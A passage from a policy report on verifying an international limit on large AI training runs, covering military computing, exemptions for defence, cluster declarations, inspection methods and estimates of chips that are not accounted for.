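AI developers supply models to run on these machines. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototype tools, with uses from combat and intelligence to logistics. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 heavily redacted pages of documents on these contracts, which his outlet, The Intercept, had to sue to obtain. The department, which now calls itself the War Department, went further on 1 May 2026 with agreements to run AI on its classified networks, according to Senator Warren's office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026). The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The agreements cover two types of network. Impact Level 6 holds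 information up to the secret level, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on* (2026), and Impact Level 7 is for more sensitive material. Anthropic is missing from the list because of a dispute over safeguards, after which the government labelled it a supply chain risk.

This is mostly about running finished models. The department says its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, had 1.3 million users in its first five months, and a limit on training would not affect them.

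Amazon's plans are much larger. It has promised to invest up to $50 billion in nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for government customers, with construction due to start in 2026. At the rate Epoch AI used to convert OpenAI's power capacity into computing capacity, that would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, enough for some 37 covered runs at once. Amazon has not divided the total between its classified regions and GovCloud, which handles unclassified work, so the military part could be small.

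The government also owns large machines. The Energy Department, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, has a supercomputer called El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, mainly for simulating nuclear weapons. El Capitan has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly equal to an H100 at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. In theory, it could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a little over two months, and no cloud company would have a record of the run. The department's Frontier and Aurora supercomputers, at Oak Ridge and Argonne, serve mostly civilian science, and the department publishes lists of projects that receive time on them.

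A site's location will become a less reliable guide to who uses it. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Army offered land on nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, to developers of commercial data centres that bring their own power supply. A commercial cloud on Fort Bragg would keep customer records like any other, but a foreign inspector would need the Army's permission to enter the base and check them against the building.

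### What American cloud records would expose

If an agreement let China read the customer records of American cloud providers, those records would include the Pentagon's. They would show which command rented how many chips, at which site and from what date. A sudden rise in a regional command's use might warn China of a military operation.

Some details of military cloud orders are already public. OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026) gives the price, award number and two-and-a-half-year length of one such order, for which Amazon was the only bidder. The Pentagon withholds these kinds of details for up to 90 days for security reasons, and then they appear on a public website.

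That order also suggests a way to limit the exposure. If the Missile Defense Agency spent its whole $398 million on chips at the price Google is paying SpaceX, about $8,400 per chip a month, it would have about 1,600 of them. Even if each did the work of two or three H100s, the agency would have far less than the 32,000 H100s' worth that a covered run needs. An agreement that made providers report only customers above a threshold near that level would leave out most defence contracts, though a suspicious rival would want to know whether several small contracts belonged to one project.

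American contract rules would restrict disclosure of the more useful records. A standard clause for Pentagon cloud contracts, DFARS's *Cloud Computing Services* (2023), forbids the provider to disclose government data without authorisation. It also limits what the provider may do with data it creates by storing or processing government data, except for its own business records, such as financial ones. On a plain reading, the clause restricts the technical data that help to tell training from inference, but not invoices. The provider must also notify the Pentagon promptly when anyone else requests the protected data, even another federal agency with a subpoena. Washington could rewrite the clause to fit a treaty, but secrecy laws might still cover the invoices.

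The Los Angeles Times reported in *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) that hundreds of Google employees urged their chief executive to refuse classified work, partly because harmful uses could happen without their knowledge.

### The thin evidence on Chinese military computing

The figure that Western reports quote most often comes from *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by Strider, a strategic intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation. The report identifies 207 Chinese-owned AI data centres, of which 106 were operating, and 318 organisations that own, run or equip them. Adding the companies' direct parents brings the number of organisations to 856. At least 88 of these have documented ties to the military or related bodies: 59 to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), 53 to the defence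 industry and 29 to bodies under US restrictions, with many in more than one group.

This count of organisations does not measure how many chips any of them has or whether an army uses them. The test for a military tie is also loose, because an organisation meets it by being registered as a PLA supplier, whatever it sells, or by being a customer of a restricted firm. By the same test, every large American cloud company would have military ties. Beijing Sinnet, a data-centre company the report flags as a registered PLA supplier, also relies on an American cloud provider's service inside China. Of the 318 organisations, 25 have done AI research with PLA-affiliated institutes since 2017, and 28 have done so with partners in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Japan. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the exercise because much of the underlying data belongs to Strider.

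The report's most direct example is a computing centre in Chengdu, which two state-owned companies and Huawei set up with about $1.5 billion. It serves general customers and also advertises "smart military" products, including drone development and military databases. The advertisement shows that the centre wants the army's business, but not that it has any.

Purchasing records give more direct evidence of hardware. Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* relays a New York Times account of a review by the data company WireScreen. The review covered about 3,800 public procurement records and found some 500 cases between 2019 and 2025 in which Chinese military units sought Nvidia products. The buyers included groups working on war games, cyber operations and simulated nuclear explosions. Many of the records point to a single server with eight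 chips. If all 500 attempts had succeeded and each had brought in one such server, the military would have gained 4,000 chips, many of them older than the H100 and spread over many sites. That is at most an eighth of what one covered run would use.

Other reviews found the same small scale. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) put the average contract between Nvidia's Chinese partners and military-linked buyers at about $250,000. It warned that an award does not prove delivery, and some buyers' names are missing from the official data. A Bloomberg review, published in The Straits Times as *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, found seven military-linked universities seeking Nvidia's H200, a more powerful successor to the H100, but no sign that they wanted large numbers. A university with deep PLA ties did buy some in October, according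 to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports that a US congressional commission concluded in November that the PLA is trying to get round export controls because Chinese chips still lag.

These small numbers do not show that the Chinese military has little computing power, because a ministry building a large secret cluster would not publish the tender. Nvidia responded to the Bloomberg story by saying that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military. If that is right, searching for Nvidia purchases is a poor way to measure the military's computing power. There is no public estimate of how many AI chips the PLA owns.

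Cloud records would probably reveal more about American military computing than Chinese, though how much more is uncertain. American defence work passes through Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, so a duty on cloud companies would expose part of it. A cluster that the PLA owned and ran itself would produce no customer record, and neither would El Capitan. Some Chinese military-linked institutions do rent, since Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University were both looking to lease H200s when Bloomberg checked. Their providers would have records, but records from inside China would not count towards the strict coverage share.

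### Defence in existing rules

Lawmakers have mostly left defence out of their rules on AI and data centres. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the operator is a public body or a private company. It does cover systems that serve both civilian and military users. The Act also requires developers to notify the European Commission about models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the earlier examples, but only if they place the model on the EU market. A defence ministry that trained a model and kept it would not have to notify the Commission.

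The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, treats defence and national security differently. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it still respects international law and its democratic institutions. A defence ministry's intelligence work could fall under either heading, and its government would be the first to decide which applies.

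The EU's rules on data-centre energy use are closest to what a computing treaty would need, because they cover buildings and apply to both in-house and rented machines. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, owners and operators must report on any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough for a few hundred H100s. The directive exempts data centres that serve defence or civil protection, but it does not mention intelligence agencies, so a civilian intelligence agency would have to rely on the directive's general protection for confidential information.

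All three texts classify activities by purpose, and none gives other states the right to check that purpose. This matters little for energy statistics, but in a training limit between rivals it would let each government decide which of its own clusters the limit covers.

### Three ways to treat a 40,000-chip cluster

Suppose a defence ministry owns 40,000 H100s in one building and says it uses them for intelligence analysis, such as translating intercepted messages and searching satellite images. The claim is plausible, since both tasks are inference and armies have many messages and images to process. At 40% of peak speed, the same chips could also reach 10^26 FLOP in about 72 days, enough for five covered training runs a year.

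#### Exempt it

If the agreement follows the European texts and exempts military clusters, the ministry would not have to disclose anything. This version is the easiest to sign and leaks no secrets, but in practice it would allow five covered runs a year at this one site and encourage the state to move a company's forbidden run into a ministry building. Limiting the exemption to small clusters would help, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 5,000 chips would take about 19 months, by which time the model might be well behind newer ones. But the ministry could split its 40,000 chips over eight exempt sites and train across all of them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use 5,000 chips as their example of a cluster that could join others in a single large run, and they expect a state that is hiding something to try this. Someone would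 also have to count the chips to know whether a cluster qualified.

#### Declare only a total

Under the next option, the ministry reports only its total number of chips, such as 40,000 H100s, without saying where they are or what they are used for. A rival can then work out the most training the armed forces could do in a year, compare the reported total with chip sales and its own intelligence, and watch for growth. The agreement could also cap the total, as arms treaties do with launchers.

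Under this military minimum, the ministry declares only its total number of chips. This is a moderate loss of secrecy, since it reveals the rough scale of the ministry's intelligence computing and little else. But the rival cannot tell from the total how the chips are distributed, which it most needs to know. Forty thousand chips in one building can carry out a covered run in ten weeks, while the same number spread over 40 laboratories, with a thousand chips each, would struggle to do it at all. Adding the size of the largest site would fix this and reveal little more. The rival still could not tell whether the chips are really used for analysis, and without addresses it would have no building to look at if it suspected that the total was too low.

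#### Allow managed access

Managed access is inspection under agreed restrictions that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses it for short-notice inspections, allowing the host state to remove papers, cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. Logging off computers does little to hinder a chemical inspection, but inspectors of an AI cluster would need to examine the computers themselves, so negotiators would need different restrictions.

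Without reading any data, inspectors at the 40,000-chip site could count the chips, check a random sample of serial numbers, read the electricity meters and look at how cables join the machines. The cables matter because inference, unlike a large training run, can use small groups of chips with little communication between groups. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving groups of, say, 128 chips fast links among themselves and only a very slow link to anything else, with enough capacity for text but too little for training. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, and it needs no access to the code.

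The ministry's cluster would become about 313 such groups. Each would have about 10 terabytes of memory, which is plenty for running a large model, and would need some 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP alone. If the ministry is telling the truth, it loses little by accepting. A refusal would be informative but would not prove a violation, because the ministry may be doing much smaller-scale training to adapt its own models to secret material. The method has two weaknesses. Researchers keep finding ways to train over slow links, and the groups could still produce answers in bulk for reinforcement learning in a run elsewhere.

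Visits alone would not be enough. If the ministry did a single 72-day run and inspectors came once a year on a random day, they would have about a 20% chance of arriving during it. With four visits, the chance would be about 58%. Both figures assume that the ministry gets no warning and cannot disguise the run. With two days' notice, it could pause the run and rearrange the cables. Inspectors would therefore want seals on the links and cameras that stay in place between visits, and the army would have to accept a rival's equipment inside its own building.

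Checking the work itself would be harder still. Scher and Thiergart discuss having a verifier re-run a sample of a cluster's declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. But the jobs here would involve intercepted messages, and they concede that such a data centre is "a tall order". In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues design a scheme for this case, assuming that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover it. The scheme combines special monitoring hardware with a jointly verified data centre that can check computations without revealing the data. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

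Even from the simplest visit, the rival would learn where the cluster is, how much power it draws and how it is cooled, which would be useful to anyone planning to disable it. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. For the 40,000-chip example, the most workable arrangement seems to be for each state to declare its total military computing and the size of its largest site, and to allow managed access only at sites big enough to complete a covered run in about six months, which means roughly 16,000 H100s or more. The ministry could avoid inspectors by keeping its sites smaller than that, though the rival would still worry about several of them training together. The United States would have to accept the same terms for the machine at Livermore that simulates nuclear warheads.

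## Can states close the gap by declaring the clusters they own?

The arrangement suggested above for a defence ministry could apply to every large cluster in a country. Each owner would describe its machines and their main uses to its own government, which would pass the declaration to the other parties or to an international inspectorate. The duty would apply whether or not the machines are rented out, so it would cover Google's and DeepSeek's as well as Oracle's. How far a rival could rely on the declarations depends on what inspectors can check, and several of the checks need equipment that nobody has built.

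### What an owner would declare

Suppose a company owns 50,000 H100s in one building and rents none of them out. For a 90-day period, it might declare the following.

| Item | Entry | Use to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Address and floor plan | Gives a building to visit |
| Owner, operator and users | The company, its parent and any tenants | Shows whether a second company also keeps records |
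| Chips | 50,000 H100s, with serial numbers | Sets the most work the site could do |
| Interconnection | All chips on one network, with its speed and the speed of any link to other sites | Shows whether the chips could work together on one run, or join chips elsewhere |
| Power | About 70 megawatts | Gives a rough check on the number of chips |
| Large workloads | One training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, smaller experiments totalling 2.4 × 10^25, and inference totalling 6 × 10^25 | Allows a comparison with the most the site could do |

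The power entry assumes about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the servers, network and cooling.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose that organisations declare both their ownership of large clusters and their use of them. The information about use would go far beyond the last row of the table and include the model itself, the training data, the code, users' questions and the intermediate results of computations. A competitor could exploit all of that, but would gain much less from knowing a building's location and number of chips. Baker and colleagues therefore want owners to submit the information about use through technology that lets an inspector run agreed tests without seeing the material. A state could probably agree to declare the information in the first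 five rows long before it agreed to give a full account of the sixth.

The agreement would also have to define a large cluster. Baker and colleagues set the threshold at thousands of high-end chips, and they count all the chips that one organisation controls as a single cluster, even across many sites. Without that rule, an owner could avoid declaring its chips by dividing them among small buildings.

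### The same duty with different evidence

A duty to declare every cluster with at least a certain number of chips would cover in-house clusters, which know-your-customer rules miss. Both governments would have the same obligations regardless of how much computing power their companies rent, and a company could not avoid the rules by moving its work in-house.

The evidence behind the declarations would still differ. If a developer rents 50,000 chips from Oracle, an inspector can check the developer's declaration against Oracle's accounts, but if Meta declares a cluster of its own, the inspector can check the declaration only against Meta's own log.

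The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a promising scheme in which developers notify their government or an international body before a very large training run, and compute providers check the notification before giving access to the chips. A company that owns its chips doesn't need a provider to give it access, so no provider would make that check. The brief also warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

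### The American reporting rule

The United States briefly had a reporting duty based on cluster size. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty covered machines in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. It applied whether or not the owner rented the machines out.

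In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making this a quarterly duty, separately from its January proposal on foreign cloud customers. Companies would have reported on clusters above 10^20 operations a second and on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including those they planned for the next six months. The proposal also raised the network speed in the definition to 300 gigabits a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the proposal appears never to have become a final rule.

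The threshold was too high for a treaty that limits training at 10^26 FLOP. At the usual rating, 10^20 operations a second is 100,000 H100s. The owner of a cluster of 90,000 would not have had to report it, although it could perform about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, enough for nearly three covered runs. The company would still have had to report the runs, but a government checking for an unreported run would have had no declared cluster to start from. The threshold was also ambiguous, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations a second when it uses less precise, 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 chips could reach it. A treaty would need to specify the precision at which operations are counted.

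The reports went only to the US government, so the order offers a model for the form that owners would fill in but does not help persuade Beijing that their answers are true.

### Three newer designs

Baker and colleagues begin with what a verifier has to establish, which they divide into four claims:

- the owner really did the work it declared;
- that work complied with the rules;
- the owner did no other large-scale work on the clusters it declared;
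- the owner has no large clusters that it left out.

A state that wanted to cheat would attack whichever claim was easiest to fake, so a set of checks is only about as strong as the weakest of them. Small evasions can also add up, as when an owner does half of a forbidden run on hidden chips and half during idle time on declared ones. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the threshold for each check at, say, half the amount that matters. Finding clusters that an owner left out is a separate problem, but inspectors can check the other claims inside buildings they already know about. Once they have verified the declared work, checking it against a simple limit on training size only requires comparing two numbers.

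Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. Their draft of November 2025 would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans all new training above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in the earlier examples, and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would have exceeded the ban's limit.

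Under the draft, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of peak speed, they would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and almost five years to reach 10^24. The limit would therefore leave some training of small models unmonitored, but make a banned run on one group of exempt chips very hard.

Under this draft, governments would combine declarations with supply-chain records, intelligence, electricity data and short-notice inspections, because Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the monitored sites. Such access is hard to avoid at so low a threshold, since a cluster of 50,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours. That run would be less than 1% of the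 work in a log examined every three months.

The threshold is low partly because AI software improves quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, if inspectors had to watch clusters of 16,000 H100s this year, they would have to watch clusters of about 5,300 next year and 1,800 the year after to catch equally capable models. The draft agreement would restrict some AI research to slow this trend. Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the political will for such an agreement today, and they propose starting with transparency measures, where ordinary declarations would fit.

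In their Oxford report of July 2025, Harack and colleagues focus on whether the checks would still work under bad conditions. They assume that developers will learn to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve quickly. Either change would force inspectors to check small data centres as well as large ones. Harack and colleagues also think states can use satellites and spies to learn the broad shape of a rival's computing and power infrastructure, but cannot reliably find out in detail what the machines compute. States need the owner's cooperation for that, so some form of declaration is hard to avoid.

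### Checking a 50,000-chip cluster

#### Count the chips

Scher and Thiergart describe visits in which inspectors count the chips at a site and install cameras to make sure none leave. MIRI's *Summary* of their work, published in March 2026, estimates that such visits could begin almost immediately with current technology. H100s usually come eight to a server, so the company in the example would have 6,250 servers. The inspectors could count them all and open a random sample.

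Inspectors need to open servers because an owner might understate how powerful its chips are. If the company had replaced 10,000 of its H100s with B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s, the site would have the capacity of 65,000 H100s, 30% more than declared. A fifth of the servers would then contain B200s, and inspectors who opened 30 servers at random would have a 99.9% chance of opening at least one of them. They would still have to identify the chips inside. Baker and colleagues suggest testing each chip against a known reference chip or, where more certainty is needed, taking it apart layer by layer and scanning it. They propose the second method because a chip designer might be working with the government under inspection.

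Electricity use is a cruder check. If a site declared at 70 megawatts draws 100 when busy, inspectors should look for undeclared chips in hidden rooms. Visiting during construction would make such rooms easier to rule out.

Chips could also report their own location, which would save inspectors many visits. A chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the signals' travel times would show roughly where it was. But a skilled attacker could extract the secret key that the chip uses to identify itself and then fake its position, so Scher and Thiergart think this method needs more secure chips.

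#### Estimate the most they could do

Once the inspectors know the number and type of chips, they can calculate the site's capacity over 90 days:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

At full speed throughout, the chips would perform 3.9 × 10^26 operations, but no real workload reaches that. The weak point of the estimate is the 40% utilisation figure. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation runs from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the skill of the engineers, and that AI training commonly reaches about 50%. A cautious inspector would choose a figure near the top of the plausible range for the work, since a government hiding a forbidden run would put good engineers on it.

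The inspector can do this calculation today with public information about chips. Better estimates would require detailed models of how fast each type of cluster can run each type of work, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

#### Compare that with the declared work

The workloads in the example declaration add up to about 1.24 × 10^26 FLOP, or 80% of the estimated capacity. That leaves 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained, which is what 10,000 of the chips could have done in the same 90 days.

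That amount is less than a third of a covered run, so it would not breach a limit of 10^26 FLOP in one quarter. But the owner could save a partly trained model and continue training it in the next quarter's unexplained time. With the same gap each quarter, the run would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 290 days without a false entry in the owner's log. Four clusters of this size, each with the same gap, could reach the limit in one quarter if they trained together.

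The assumption about utilisation makes a large difference to the result.

| Assumed utilisation | Most the cluster could do in 90 days (FLOP) | Share that declared work explains | Unexplained (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 × 10^26 | 80% | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 1.9 × 10^26 | 64% | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| 60% | 2.3 × 10^26 | 53% | 1.1 × 10^26 |

At 60%, the unexplained part is large enough for a covered run, although the declaration has not changed.

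This can leave honest owners unable to account for all their capacity. If the inspector assumes 50% and a company's engineers manage only 30%, the company can explain no more than 60% of its capacity, even with a perfect log. Baker and colleagues suggest the verifier could help such owners run their machines more efficiently. They concede this would mean giving technology to a rival, though they think the gains would be limited.

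Electricity meters would reduce the gap by showing when chips were idle. The site has 108 million chip-hours in the quarter, and the declared work accounts for 86.4 million of them at 40% utilisation. If meters on the servers' power supplies showed that 12 million of the remaining chip-hours were idle, the unexplained work would fall from 3.1 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The meters are ordinary devices, but inspectors would need seals and cameras to stop the owner from tampering with them.

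A meter could also help to estimate how many operations the chips performed while they were busy, but that is much harder. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the kind of arithmetic, the traffic to its memory and even the temperature, and an owner could exploit these differences. Suppose one server can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B in a day, and another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The owner declares that each server is doing its slower job, 200 units in all, while each does its faster job, producing 400. A power reading consistent with either job would not reveal the other 200 units. Baker and colleagues propose refusing to accept needlessly inefficient combinations of servers and jobs, and comparing each job's pattern of power use with the pattern such work normally produces. Researchers have not yet established how easily an owner could fake the pattern.

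#### Re-run samples of the declared work

The comparison assumes that the declared work happened. A state hiding a large run would have a motive to invent permitted work, because each false log entry would account for some of the chip-hours the hidden run used.

Inspectors could test the log by rerunning small parts of the recorded work. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Inspectors could pick two consecutive checkpoints at random, start from the earlier one, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the later one. For inference, they would put the same questions to the same model and compare the answers. Small differences in rounding can change an answer, so Baker and colleagues would have owners record the software's random choices, repeat questions in the same batches, and use whole-number arithmetic.

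If re-running reliably exposed false entries, inspectors would need only a few samples to catch a large hidden run. To hide 10^26 FLOP in one quarter at the example site and still account for all its capacity, the owner would have to invent about 64% of the log. Five random samples would then have about a 99% chance of including a false entry. If the owner spread the run over a year, it would have to invent only 16% of the log, but 20 samples would still have about a 97% chance of including a false entry. MIRI's ban at 10^24 FLOP would be harder to enforce this way, because a single banned run would account for only 0.6% of a quarter's log and inspectors would need about 460 samples for a 95% chance of finding it.

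The computing required would also be modest. If each sample covered a thousandth of the quarter's declared work, 20 samples would occupy about 800 H100s for 90 days.

But both sides would have to trust the machines that do the re-runs. Baker and colleagues describe a small cluster in which the verifier supplies and operates the chips, while the owner supervises their use, guards the exits and controls how much information leaves. Ideally the verifier would learn little more than a yes or no. Nobody has built such a cluster for rival governments.

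The test could also fail. An owner might hide finished results in the training data and write code that copies them out, so that a sample appears to reproduce work that never took place. Requiring all training code to follow a standard structure would make this harder, but Baker and colleagues consider detecting such tricks an open problem. The probabilities above apply only if researchers solve it. Those probabilities also exclude non-AI work, such as weather simulation, for which inspectors would need separate tests.

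In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, Cankaya proposes a system meant to keep a cluster's owner from rewriting its records before an inspection. Small devices on the cluster's network cables would copy the data passing through and turn it into hashes, short codes computed from the data. The verifier would receive only the hashes, while the owner kept the data. Later the verifier would choose some hashes at random, and the owner would have to produce the matching data inside a sealed computing room, where the verifier's software could test it. Data altered in the meantime would not match its hash.

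Cankaya wants the devices to use existing components, cost less than 10% as much as the hardware they monitor, and take weeks or months to deploy. The paper is a draft for criticism, and its design depends on guards, cameras and inspections to stop anyone from rewiring the devices.

Cankaya also argues that totals such as a model's training FLOP are too coarse to expose covert work. This objection is strongest for agreements that forbid particular uses of AI, which totals cannot reveal. Totals are more useful for verifying a limit on training size, because they show how much work needs explaining. But the table above shows that they can leave enough work unexplained to hide a covered run.

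Estimates of when the missing equipment could be ready vary widely. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of a tamper-resistant monitor for existing chips in less than two years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that some experts think verification through AI hardware would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. This disagreement is a reason not to rely on the equipment in a treaty's first years.

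#### Ask the staff

Interviews need no new hardware. They are especially useful at in-house clusters, where no cloud provider can contradict the owner and employees are the most likely source of a second account.

Baker and colleagues describe a procedure in which the employer periodically sends relevant staff to an office that the inspectors control. Each employee would read the part of the declaration that covers their own work and say whether it is accurate. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that the employer could not identify a whistleblower by how long they stayed. Large projects involve many people who might notice a false declaration. The GPT-4 paper credits 287 contributors, the Llama 3 paper 529 and the Gemini paper 1,254.

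The numbers overstate the protection, because a government could give a secret run to a few carefully chosen people and watch them closely. Automation may also reduce how many people need to know about the run. Baker and colleagues consider the method available now but are unsure how reliable it is.

#### Deal with what remains

An unexplained 3 × 10^25 FLOP is a reason to ask questions, and an agreement would have to specify in advance what those questions are and what happens if the answers are poor. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and a closer investigation. After that, inspectors could ask for more intrusive access or a temporary pause at the cluster, and other states could impose partial penalties.

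A stray error in a chip's memory or a bug in the inspectors' software could produce a mismatch. Cankaya points out that owners have less to fear from cheating if they can always blame a malfunction, but that the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every error as a breach. In the example, the company could reasonably offer the meter readings first. If these left most of the gap unexplained for several quarters, the inspectors would have good grounds to demand more access.

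### Checked declarations compared with cloud records

Once foreign inspectors have counted the chips, a declaration is better evidence of what a site could do than a cloud record is. Customer records list the capacity a provider rented out and omit machines it kept for itself.

Checking a training limit requires knowing what the chips did, and how well cloud records show this compared with inspections of an in-house cluster depends on who wrote the records. Oracle's records of a Chinese customer in Malaysia would be stronger evidence than anything inspectors could establish today about an in-house cluster of the same size, because they would contain hours and payments recorded by a company that Beijing does not control. Inspectors of the in-house cluster would have an upper limit on how much computing it could have done, some meter readings, whatever the staff told them, and a log that the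 owner wrote.

If inspectors have visited the site and questioned the staff, a rival should probably trust a declaration more than a record from a cloud provider under the same government as its customer, though having both would be best. If researchers found a reliable way to re-run the declared work, a checked declaration would become stronger evidence than any cloud record on its own, because a successful re-run would confirm the work itself, which customer records cannot do.

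For now, declarations would not put the two countries on equal terms. The United States could compare some Chinese declarations with foreign providers' records, while China would have to rely on chip counts, meters and interviews inside American data centres.

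## Could undeclared clusters be found?

Chip counts, meters and staff interviews only help at buildings that inspectors know about. A state could describe twenty clusters truthfully and leave out a twenty-first, as Iraq did with much of its nuclear work before 1991. Inspectors can look for the missing cluster either by comparing the number of chips the country has obtained with the number it has declared, or by searching for the building.

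### Balancing the chips

The comparison is a simple piece of bookkeeping:

chips made or imported − chips lost or retired − chips declared = chips unaccounted for.

For one company, journalists have in effect compared the chips it imported with the chips found at its sites. Epoch AI cites reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025, and that Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents, enough for three covered runs at once. The allegation that these chips went to China has not been proven.

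A balance for a whole country works the same way, except that most of the entries are estimates. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had made or legally imported about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and that smugglers had brought in another 290,000 to 1.6 million. The other two entries in the table, for chips lost or retired and chips that Beijing declares, are invented.

| H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Low smuggling estimate | Median | High |
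|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China or legally imported | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Smuggled in | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Lost or retired (invented) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Declared (invented) | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Unaccounted for | −110,000 | 260,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Covered runs those chips could do at once | None | 8 | 37 |

The smuggling estimate is so uncertain that a declaration could be complete or could omit more than a million H100-equivalents. The low and high ends of the estimate differ by 1.31 million, enough for about 41 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP. That number of runs is an upper limit, because the chips would have to be together in suitable clusters, and one dealer in China told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. However, about half of the alleged total comes from a single case, in which US prosecutors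 accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware.

Inspectors could narrow the range by counting the declared chips themselves. If they found all 1.5 million, they would know that at least 400,000 smuggled chips had entered the country, and they could discard the low estimate. The count would not lower the high estimate.

Epoch AI estimated its range in two ways. The first starts with publicly alleged diversions, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and scales them up to account for undetected cases. Depending on the assumed detection rate, the total would be between about 350,000 and 2.8 million, before any discount for false or exaggerated allegations. Epoch AI's middle assumption, a 25% detection rate, is an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, not a measurement. The second method multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips inside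 China, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000.

The medians were 530,000 for diversions and 700,000 for resales. Epoch AI averaged the two simulations, giving more weight to diversions, and the averaging narrowed the interval. An inspector using only the resale figures would have a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million, a gap equal to about 65 covered runs.

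Smuggling is the largest source of error, but the other entries are uncertain too. ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei has supplied between 560,000 and 1.1 million chips, and the difference is enough for about 17 covered runs. Chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, and Epoch AI warns in the *Methodology* for its count of chip owners that weeks or months can pass before the chips are running. Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. The parties would need to agree on a single date for all entries and decide whether chips in a warehouse count.

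Retired chips are hard to count. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, publishes a good deal about its machines, but to count its chips Epoch AI still had to assume that about half of the 17,000 it owned in 2022 went out of use the following year. An agreement could require owners to show inspectors their retired chips before removing them from their records.

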